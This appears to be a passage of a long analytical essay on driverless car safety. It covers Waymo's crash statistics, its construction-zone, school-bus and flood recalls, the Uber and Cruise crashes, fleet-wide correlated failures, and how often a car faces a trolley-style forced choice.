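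The table below uses the published rates to estimate roughly how much these choices could matter for injury crashes. The row for full cars applies Jang's ratio of 44 to 28 to Waymo's own count.

| Assumption | Predicted for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own method | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 696 | 183 | 74% fewer |
| Whole urban area as the San Francisco benchmark | 625 | 183 | 71% fewer |
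| Every Waymo has someone on board | 1,024 | 285 | 72% fewer |
| All three changes together | 425 | 285 | 33% fewer |

The last row is harsher on the Waymos than the evidence warrants, because people certainly leave some injury crashes unreported. Even in that row, the Waymos have the lower crash rate.

Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match police records, which count only vehicles that took part in the collision. This could make its cars look safer than they are. If a Waymo's sudden manoeuvre made two other drivers hit each other, the comparison would not include that crash.

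### The insurers' study and other checks

Teoh and colleagues avoided most of Waymo's adjustments by judging each crash separately. They collected 1,692 federal filings from July 2021 to December 2024, merged duplicates, and removed incidents that happened on private land or while a human was driving, along with those that weren't really crashes. That left 736 crashes from all companies. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymos with no human driver.

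Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. That makes Waymo's rate 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its injury-crash rate was 81% lower.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. We can learn very little from the Austin result because Waymo had driven only 555,000 driverless miles there and had two crashes, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. With one crash, its rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate, and with three it would have been 55% higher. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

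A weakness of the IIHS method is that it relies on short accounts written by the companies themselves. When Jang used an AI model to classify such accounts, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other party. The accounts also often left out police involvement.

Human readers face the same omissions. Teoh and colleagues found signs of police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had judged not worth reporting, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. They took this to mean that their method, if anything, overstates the number of crashes that reach the police. But the "no" group is so large that 16% of it affects the total. Applying all three percentages to Waymo's driverless crashes gives about 83 with police involvement instead of 64, which lowers the reduction to a still substantial 59%.

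Waymo's method was also peer reviewed in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than among human drivers, with an interval of 87% to 99%, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more common. Claims Journal (2026) reports a 79% overall reduction in injury crashes.

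This paper, the IIHS study and Waymo's website all use the same federal crash reports and Waymo's own mileage, so their agreement does more to support the methods than to add evidence. Insurance claims are a separate source of data. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, carried out with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer liability claims for bodily injury over 25 million miles than human drivers. The reduction was 90% when compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment.

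### Deaths

None of these results settles whether driverless cars kill fewer people. Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category but does not compare them separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, published the best-known estimate of the distance required in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Suppose a fleet has a death rate of r per mile. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is

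P(no deaths) = e^−rn

American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To find how far a fleet must go before a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke at that rate, set the probability to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = −ln 0.05 / r = 2.996 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet that drives this far without a death has shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. Showing that it is 20% safer would take 344 million miles without a death, though people often mistake the shorter distance for the one needed to show this. But a fleet that was 20% safer would average three deaths over 344 million miles, and would have only a one-in-twenty chance of none. Reliably distinguishing such a fleet from human drivers by counting deaths would take more than 10 billion miles.

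The required distance also rises with each death, from 275 million miles with none to 435 million with one and 578 million with two.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of RAND's figure, and its record is not clean. The Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes involving Waymos without a human driver as of early October 2026, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them:

- In San Francisco, a collision involving at least five other vehicles and an empty Waymo killed one person and an animal. The newspaper gives only the month, January. The year must be 2025, because it calls this the first such death and the IIHS study found none up to the end of 2024.
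- In Arizona in 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road, where he suffered fatal injuries.
- In Dallas in August 2026, a pedestrian died in a crash in which a Waymo was one of the vehicles.

The first two fall within the period and areas of Waymo's figures, so they are probably two of its three serious crashes.

RAND's national rate is a poor benchmark for Waymo's cars because it includes freeways and rural roads. It has also changed over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. Excluding freeways, human drivers in Waymo's first four cities were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, compared with Waymo's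 two.

Ordinary human drivers would do that well about 6% of the time. So the evidence leans towards Waymo's cars having fewer fatal crashes than people, but it doesn't meet the usual standard of proof. If both rates held for another 270 million miles, Waymo's total would be four fatal crashes, compared with an expected twelve for human drivers over the same distance, which would meet that standard. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in March, driving those extra miles would take a little over a year.

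### Tesla and the other companies

Waymo's crash record doesn't show how safe other companies' driverless cars are. Those companies use different software and sensors, and they don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out. Federal data can't fill the gap, because most of the driverless crashes in it involve Waymo. Jang found that one common way of identifying driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 yields 455 involving Waymo and only one involving any other company. With a broader definition, Waymo still accounts for 79% of the crashes.

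Tesla has reportedly claimed about 3.1 million driverless miles without an injury, but this is unconfirmed. At Waymo's benchmark rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about 11.7 over that distance, so a count of zero would be impressive if true. The IIHS rate for Austin, which isn't corrected for unreported crashes, gives only 4.4, but even at that rate the chance of human drivers having none would be just over 1%.

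At the benchmark rate, human drivers would be expected to have 3.1 × 0.21 = 0.65 serious-injury crashes, and would have none about half the time. We could therefore learn almost nothing from Tesla's clean record, which would be consistent with a serious-crash rate more than four times the human benchmark. A fleet needs about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers.

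The benchmark may not be a fair comparison for Tesla anyway. In early October its taxis in Austin stopped at 11 p.m., and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company was still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so a fleet that stays off the road then should have a lower crash rate than the all-day average, even if it drives no better than people.

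### How safe is safe enough?

Kalra and David Groves, also of RAND, argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that a company could release its cars once it had proved they were slightly safer than human drivers. In their model, as Waymo summarises it, releasing such cars prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

Whether releasing driverless cars early saves lives overall can depend on how the public reacts to early crashes, as a simple calculation with mostly invented figures shows. About 42,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars that are 10% safer did a tenth of all driving, they would save 420 lives a year, or 4,200 over ten years that would otherwise be spent waiting for a better car. Suppose the better car is 90% safer and does half of all driving, saving 18,900 lives a year. If a few shocking early crashes turned the public against the technology and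 delayed that stage by three months, more people would die because of the delay than early release had saved.

Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, one involving Uber in 2018 and the other General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programmes. The case for early release is therefore strongest when the cars are already much safer than human drivers and the companies are open about what goes wrong.

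Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, thinks the public is now the main obstacle to adopting driverless cars. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), he argues that people accept about 115 road deaths a day from human drivers but expect machines to be faultless, and that this double standard leads to more deaths by slowing adoption. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, makes the same complaint in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*.

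Slotkin blames drivers' illusions about how safely they drive. Nearly every driver claims to be above average, a finding that psychologists have repeated across countries since at least 1981. Someone who believes they have a quarter of the average risk will see a car that is 50% safer than the average driver as twice as dangerous as driving themselves, and will want it to be at least 75% safer before they get in.

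Most drivers can, however, be right to believe they are safer than average. If 90 of every 100 drivers had half the average risk and the other ten had 5.5 times the average, 90% would be safer than average. Real risk is also uneven, because drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers cause more than their share of crashes. A careful driver can therefore reasonably ask for more than an improvement on the average driver. But crash reductions of 80% or 90% would satisfy many careful drivers, and people outside the car benefit whenever a driverless car replaces a more dangerous driver.

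Teoh and colleagues reject the idea that a fleet is "safe" just because it outperforms human drivers. They also warn that robotaxis could offset some of the benefit by adding traffic. Waymo answers that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes. At Waymo's injury-crash rate, 100 miles in its cars carry the same risk as 18 miles of human driving, so they reduce injury crashes overall if they replace more than 18 human-driven miles. They add to injury crashes if most of the passengers would otherwise have walked or taken the train, or if the cars spend much of their time empty.

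Other critics object to the pace. Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that he wished for "a slow stroll towards safe mobility" instead of a race. A good record in five areas does not guarantee a good record in the next ten, or with the next version of the software. Waymo's totals combine all the versions it has used. The company says it tests every release against fixed criteria before using it on the road. At 4 million miles a week, the whole fleet would then need more than three weeks without a serious crash to show that the new version was no worse than human drivers.

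## Failures in unusual situations and across whole fleets

A fleet can have a very good crash record and still drive badly in rare situations, because those situations make up so few of its miles. Waymo's figure, for example, is 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that holds on ordinary roads, but one mile in a thousand is unusual and the car is ten times as likely as a person to crash there, its overall crash rate would be 0.999 × 0.18 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.19 of the human rate. That is 81% fewer crashes instead of 82%. The one-in-a-thousand and tenfold figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that people crash equally often on both kinds of mile.

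The overall rate matters most in deciding whether to allow driverless cars at all, because it covers everyone who gets hurt. But forced choices are unusual, so the average is weak evidence of how a car would handle one. The unusual situations that driverless cars have already met are better evidence, though nearly all of them were much easier than a trolley problem.

### Construction zones

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

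The first known trouble with construction zones came the following spring, and Waymo gave the dates in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign and into planned roadworks, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures. Then, on 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where work was going on.

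That makes 13 entries in just over five weeks. Waymo gave two causes but did not say how many entries each explained. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes drove into one by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second cause is a small failure to minimise harm. With a closed lane on one side and some other hazard ahead, the software scored the closed lane as the better option. A system that scores the objects it can detect may well rate a closed lane highly, since the lane is empty until the car reaches the crew.

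In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade said that his robotaxi sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance, and that he expected to die in it. He describes only one ride, but Waymo also said in its filing that its cars could drive through construction zones "at speed".

Waymo stopped freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami in May (SFist, 2026), and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June. Passenger rides resumed on Phoenix freeways on 29 July, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*, and later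 in other cities.

On 5 November three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers hold back all the traffic behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from driverless operation and testing on the state's freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV stressed that these incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents.

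Waymo replied that the Route 101 encounters "did not involve any injuries or collisions", a statement that The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* carries. Nobody has disputed this, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The spring and autumn entries add up to 16. If each had a probability p of ending in a collision, the chance of 16 entries without one would be

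P(no collisions) = (1 − p)¹⁶

which stays above 5% until p reaches about 17%. So even if none of the 16 cars hit anything, the true risk could be as high as one collision in every six entries. Seven of the cars went in on the same day and three on another, so they are not really 16 separate tests, and the true risk could be higher still.

Waymo also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. That is hard to reconcile with three cars making the same mistake at the same roadworks, five months after a recall meant to prevent it.

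WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies autonomous vehicles, thinks the cars are still safer than human drivers but says they often "can't understand context". In the traffic break, for example, a car that considers only the positions and speeds of vehicles would see the patrol car holding back traffic as a slow vehicle with space beside it, which it would normally overtake. A human driver knows why the police car is there, or at least guesses that they shouldn't overtake it.

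### School buses and floods

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, and wait until the signals end. Other states have similar laws. In autumn 2025 some Waymos stopped correctly but drove off too early. A second recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces this to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", including buses. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding the bus up and moved off to clear the way.

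The rule about priority vehicles was sensible and had been in the software without causing this behaviour. It became dangerous when engineers changed the predictions that fed into it. A federal investigation began after a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a bus, then steered round its front and passed close to students who were getting off, according to NHTSA (2025). Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's other co-chief executive, called that kind of incident an "edge case". Austin's school district eventually documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools documented six.

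Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and announced the recall in December. A year later NHTSA opened a query into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents reported to it had happened after 17 November. Waymo said in a statement, reported by Reuters in The Straits Times, that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but police issue a citation only when somebody records and reports the violation, and schools were on holiday for part of that time.

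In one of the later incidents, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence from video. The car sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The car then drove past the bus. There was no crash.

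Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was loading, so the Waymo did no worse than the people around it. But the case weakens the idea that a person on call can make up for the software's limits, because the Waymo was correctly waiting until the agent's error led it to go. The NTSB's preliminary findings do not explain why the agent made the error, and the investigation continues.

A flood in April 2026 exposed a different weakness, in which the software detected a danger but responded wrongly. On a road with a 40 mph limit, an empty Waymo detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Slowing down is a reasonable response to most uncertain objects, but it doesn't make deep water safe to enter. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim measure, kept them off fast roads when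 there was a risk of flooding. In May it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and because more of its cars had driven into flooded areas, SFist reported.

Other companies have similar problems. After one of its vehicles drove into an active emergency, Zoox recalled more than a hundred of them in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026).

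### Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

Nobody was hurt in the construction zones or beside the school buses. Two earlier crashes, one involving an Uber test car and the other a Cruise taxi, show what can happen when a car makes a similar error with a person in the road. Both crashes also involved a design decision that looked purely technical but determined in advance whose safety would come second.

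On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a human operator at the wheel, so it was not driverless. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash reconstructed what the software did:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and labelled her a vehicle |
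| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Labelled her a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Labelled her "other", partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Labelled her a bicycle in the car's path, and began a one-second hold on emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Ended the hold, sounded an alarm and began to slow gently |
| 0 | Hit her at 39 mph |

The software had more than five seconds to react, which was plenty, but each time it changed her label it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also could not classify someone as a pedestrian crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk.

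Uber's engineers added the one-second hold because they worried about false alarms, in which a car brakes violently for a plastic bag or a patch of steam. The hold gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over. After that, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed gently and left the rest to the operator. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to stop the two systems interfering with each other.

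When the hold began, the car was doing about 43 mph and was some 22 metres from Herzberg. By a rough calculation, if it had responded then, with the 0.3-second delay and hard braking from the earlier stopping-distance example, it would have hit her at about 24 mph instead of 39. If it had started to brake 2.6 seconds before impact, it would have stopped well short of her.

Uber's engineers had reason to limit false alarms, which do hurt people. Sudden stops, often for debris that wasn't there, were the most common cause of injury among test drivers in workplace data that TechCrunch obtained on Waymo and Zoox, according to Engadget. But the one-second delay the engineers chose made the ride smoother and safer for people in the car by putting people in front of it in more danger, and they relied on an operator to offset that danger. The operator was looking at a phone, which the NTSB named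 as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

Uber suspended its tests, closed its Arizona programme and resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December. It agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, in December 2020. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

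The Cruise crash, in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, involved a driverless car. A human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the Cruise's lane. The Cruise braked too late, hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report includes an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software had registered a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after a minor collision like this, because a car stopped in a live lane is a hazard. One of the side cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car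 had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Pulling over, which is good advice after a minor collision, was disastrous here because the software was wrong about what had happened. A rule to stay put until someone had checked under the car would have spared her the worst of the harm. But such a rule can also leave cars blocking traffic, as stalled driverless cars have done in San Francisco.

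The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of withholding the video of the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, however, found that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video to officials over a poor internet connection and then failed to mention what it showed. Cruise recalled 950 cars, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

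### One fault in every car

Cars that share software tend to fail together, whereas one human driver's mistake doesn't make another driver more likely to make it. Suppose a thousand cars each meet the same unusual situation, such as a traffic light that has lost power. If a thousand people are driving and each has a 1% chance of making an error, about ten will, and more than twenty would be very unusual. If one program is driving all the cars and there is a 1% chance that it has a fault for this situation, the average is still ten errors, but there is a 99% chance that no car makes one and a 1% chance that they all do.

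Cars with the same software don't always fail together, because they approach from different angles with different sensor readings, so some handle a situation where others fail. Human mistakes can also spread, as when five drivers go past the same school bus. But the 18 May entries, in which seven Waymos went through the cones in a day, look much more like shared failure than bad luck.

The usual margins of error in driverless crash statistics, including those for Waymo's three serious crashes, assume that crashes happen independently. A fault that appears in every car at once breaks that assumption, so a good record so far gives less assurance about next year than those margins imply.

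In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymos stopped and blocked the streets. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that the staff fell behind, and cars were left waiting. Each request was reasonable by itself, but the cars failed together because they shared a small group of remote staff as well as their software. Riggs cited the episode when he criticised Waymo's lack of openness about its data, in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

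Something similar may have happened in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when disabled Waymos probably contributed to heavy congestion, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). Engadget reports that a system malfunction in Wuhan, China, stopped at least 100 driverless taxis in the middle of the road in 2026. A hundred stopped cars can delay an ambulance, and their passengers may have to get out among moving traffic.

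The same connection lets a company repair every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. Waymo imposed its flood restrictions on the whole fleet on the day of the incident, and its construction-zone update reached every driverless car within two weeks. A good software fix can stop thousands of cars from passing stopped school buses, including cars that have never encountered one, while a fine may correct only the driver who receives it.

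How much this helps depends on how fast the company notices the fault and whether it understands it. The update that introduced the school-bus fault reached most of Waymo's fleet in mid-September 2025, and the first repaired cars were on the road on 5 November. NHTSA gives a figure of 2 million miles a week for that period, so Waymo's cars drove about 14 million miles between those dates. Further incidents of the kind the repairs were meant to prevent occurred after both the school-bus and construction-zone repairs.

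### Moral rules applied to the wrong facts

A harm-minimising rule picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total expected harm, so its choices are only as good as the software's detection of who is in the road. Suppose a car has a rule to swerve towards one person when that is the only way to avoid hitting five, and that Waymo's fleet meets this situation two or three times a year, as in the earlier invented example. Suppose also that once in a million rides, another invented figure, the software detects five people in the lane who aren't there, with one real person beside them. At half a million rides a week, that would happen 26 times a year. About ten out of every eleven swerves would then endanger an uninvolved person without saving anyone.

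A harm-minimising rule can handle uncertainty as long as the probabilities are accurate. If the software correctly assigned such a sighting a one in eleven chance of being genuine, it would count the five people as 5 × 1/11, or about 0.45 of a person, and the car would stay in its lane. Accurate probabilities are hard to get for scenes that the cars have hardly ever met, because engineers find out how often a label is wrong by counting past errors. Cruise's software responded as though the car had been hit from the side, so a more humane rule for side impacts would not have helped the woman under the car.

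Swerving to save the greater number also requires the software to get more right than braking does. To brake hard in its lane, a car has to detect something solid ahead and estimate roughly how far away it is. Before a swerve, the software has to establish that there are five people ahead, that they won't get clear by themselves, that braking can't save them, and who is in the path of the swerve. Software that can still misidentify a construction site as an open lane should require very strong evidence before steering at anyone.

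## How often a car must choose whom to hit

In nearly all the failures described so far, the car had a safe option and missed it. A forced choice has no safe option, so somebody has to decide in advance whom the car should put at risk. The more often such choices arise, the more urgent that decision is. Somewhere in the country, a car might have to choose between five people in its lane and one person beside it every day, or a whole fleet might never face that choice.

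### A rough estimate

The expected number of forced choices is

miles driven × injury crashes per mile × share of those crashes that offer a choice of victim

Waymo's crash record shows 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The share of these crashes in which the car must choose whom to hit is unknown. If it were 1 in 1,000, the cars would face 0.67 × 0.001 = 0.00067 such choices per million miles, or one about every 1.5 billion miles.

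At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would face a forced choice about once every seven years. A single car that drives 15,000 miles a year would face one about every 100,000 years. But Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and if driverless cars drove all of them, they would face more than 2,100 forced choices a year, or about six a day.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share:

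| Share of injury crashes that offer a choice | Waymo's fleet, at 4 million miles a week | All driving in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | One in about nine months | 59 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | One in about seven years | 6 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | One in about 72 years | 4 a week |

So forced choices might well happen daily in a country where every car was driverless. Waymo's fleet can't be facing them that often, because at these rates it has an injury crash of any kind only once every two or three days.

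The national figures are rougher than Waymo's. Waymo's rate comes from busy city streets, which have more crashes per mile than most American roads, and it counts every car in a crash, so a collision between two driverless cars would count twice. For both reasons, six a day seems too high. But the rate excludes freeways, where a car is more likely to have a real choice between braking and swerving.

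Better evidence about the share is hard to find. Planetizen's *Macabre Ethical Dilemmas* noted a "dearth of statistics" on crashes that involve fatal dilemmas, but said such crashes were probably uncommon. Police reports describe what a vehicle hit, but seldom what it would have hit if the driver had turned the other way. Researchers could reconstruct a large sample of crashes, including everyone nearby, and simulate every manoeuvre open to the car. The reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler used the right technique, but they included at most two parties per crash, so they can't show who else a swerve would have endangered.

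Examining Waymo's crashes would not settle the question either. Even if investigators found no forced choice in any of its 183 injury crashes, the true share could still be as high as 1 in 61, by the reasoning RAND applied to deaths. That share would mean nearly a hundred forced choices a day nationwide.

Engineers' experience is even weaker evidence. According to Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016), Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's X division, said that its cars had not met anything close to a trolley problem in millions of miles. If "millions" meant three million, the absence of such cases rules out only rates above about one per million miles, roughly 1,500 times the estimate above.

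In *Let the policymakers handle the "trolley" problems*, the programmer Brad Templeton estimates that a car would have to choose whom to hit once "in billions of miles". Robohub's version of the essay says "a billion miles", which would mean about nine such choices a day across all American driving. That is close to the estimate based on 1 in 1,000, but one number is a guess and the other rests on an assumption, so their agreement is little evidence that either is right.

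### Whether the car can simply brake

Some engineers think a driverless car will never have to choose whom to hit. David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, calls the driverless trolley problem a myth in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). He argues that, in theory, a driverless car could not end up unable to prevent a crash. The French magazine followed its summary of his claim with "Vraiment ?" ("Really?").

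Some crashes would be unavoidable even for a car that knew everything about its surroundings and reacted almost instantly, as the American transport researcher Noah Goodall pointed out in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014). Another Goodall paper, *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, uses the robotics term "inevitable collision state" for a situation in which every possible movement leads to a crash. Replacing all human drivers would not remove the danger, because animals, pedestrians and cyclists would still get in the way. In 2000, American vehicles had 256,000 crashes with wildlife, 73,000 with pedestrians and 51,000 with cyclists. In Santa Monica, according to Waymo, the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge but still hit her.

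A more modest version of the engineers' claim is much stronger. Robohub's *slow down that runaway ethical trolley* argues that a car can drive carefully enough to avoid most such situations, and can stop quickly to limit the harm in the rest. The stopping distances worked out earlier support this, since a car going slightly slower can stop before it hits anything.

Careful driving doesn't settle what a car does when a collision is unavoidable. Stanford HAI's *designing ethical self driving cars* discusses responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules for keeping a certain distance around the car. If everyone followed them, there would be no collisions. The rules don't cover unavoidable collisions, but a car that follows them will still do something in one, perhaps brake in its lane.

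In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory and Vehicle Dynamics* (2019), the philosopher Rebecca Davnall accepts that braking is a choice and argues that it is the right one. She considers a well-maintained car that will hit something whether it brakes in a straight line or swerves while braking. She sets aside brake failure, which would make the car more like Foot's tram, because it is rare in modern vehicles and a driverless car could monitor its brakes and require a service. Because the obstacle is already within stopping distance, any useful swerve must be sharp for the car's speed, and a sharp swerve risks losing control. That risk would be justified only if the car had detailed information about what it would hit instead, which Davnall thinks it will hardly ever have. She concludes that braking in a straight line is always the least risky option.

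"Always" is too strong, because her argument covers only crashes that involve no other vehicle on the road, and most of Waymo's injury crashes did involve one. Her argument is also much more persuasive at low speed than at high speed, which matters for an objection by another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich.

In 2018 Himmelreich argued that the trolley problem places contradictory requirements on a car. If the car is moving slowly enough to make a meaningful decision, it can probably avoid the dilemma, but if it is moving too fast to avoid it, it probably lacks the control to decide whom to hit.

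On the earlier figures, which assume a dry road and a perfectly executed manoeuvre, he is right at speeds below about 25 mph, where a car that has room to swerve also has room to stop. At 30 mph, there is a stretch of about 2 metres where the car is too close to stop but could still swerve around the obstacle, and it crosses that stretch in about a seventh of a second. At 70 mph, the stretch is about 41 metres long and takes 1.3 seconds to cross, which is plenty of time for a computer to choose.

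Himmelreich's argument is therefore stronger for city streets than for freeways. A car on a freeway can have time to choose, although it may lose control if it swerves. Even with enough time, it must choose whom to hit only if somebody is in the path of the swerve. A fleet that stays off freeways avoids the roads where its cars would be most likely to face such a choice.

### What a rare case can teach

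If forced choices are this rare, philosophical debate about them may be a waste of time, or even harmful. Axios' *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (2019) suggests that coverage of such dilemmas may add to public distrust of driverless cars.

The most direct defence of trolley cases is *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), by the philosopher Geoff Keeling. He grants for the sake of argument that driverless cars will never face a trolley case. He compares the cases to the ideal gas law in physics, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. The law assumes that gas particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law still predicts how real gases behave in a wide range of conditions. In the same way, a trolley case leaves out the details of a real crash to test whether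 one feature of an action makes a moral difference.

Keeling uses this method against one paper's claim that avoiding harm is the main safety goal for any driver, human or machine. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If the driverless car brakes, the motorcycle will hit the crowd and kill several people. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but deflect the skid and save the crowd. A car programmed only to minimise total harm must accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, because a duty to kill the motorcyclist would demand too much, and most readers will probably agree. If braking is permissible, something besides the amount of harm matters, and engineers should know that before they write a rule that aims only to reduce harm.

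This reply holds however rarely anyone skids towards a crowd, but it depends on people's judgements about invented cases being reliable. Moral philosophers can't check those judgements by measurement, as a physicist can with a gas.

Other critics accept that imaginary cases can be useful but think trolley cases leave out too much. Davnall summarises three reasons from a 2016 paper by Nyholm and Smids. Car designers have plenty of time to decide, while the person at the switch has almost none. Trolley cases omit the setting, such as the railway company's safety policy, which a passer-by who climbs the fence to reach the switch does not know. They also fix the outcomes in advance, whereas the outcomes of a car's choices are uncertain.

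The extra time makes the philosophers' method more suitable, since a design team can consider a case as slowly as philosophers do in a seminar. Keeling agrees that trolley cases often leave out who caused the collision and whether a manufacturer owes special protection to its passengers. He says these cases can't give the whole answer, but if the difference between killing someone and letting someone die matters, it still matters when responsibility is also relevant. That seems right, and it also means that nobody should copy a verdict from a trolley case straight into a car.

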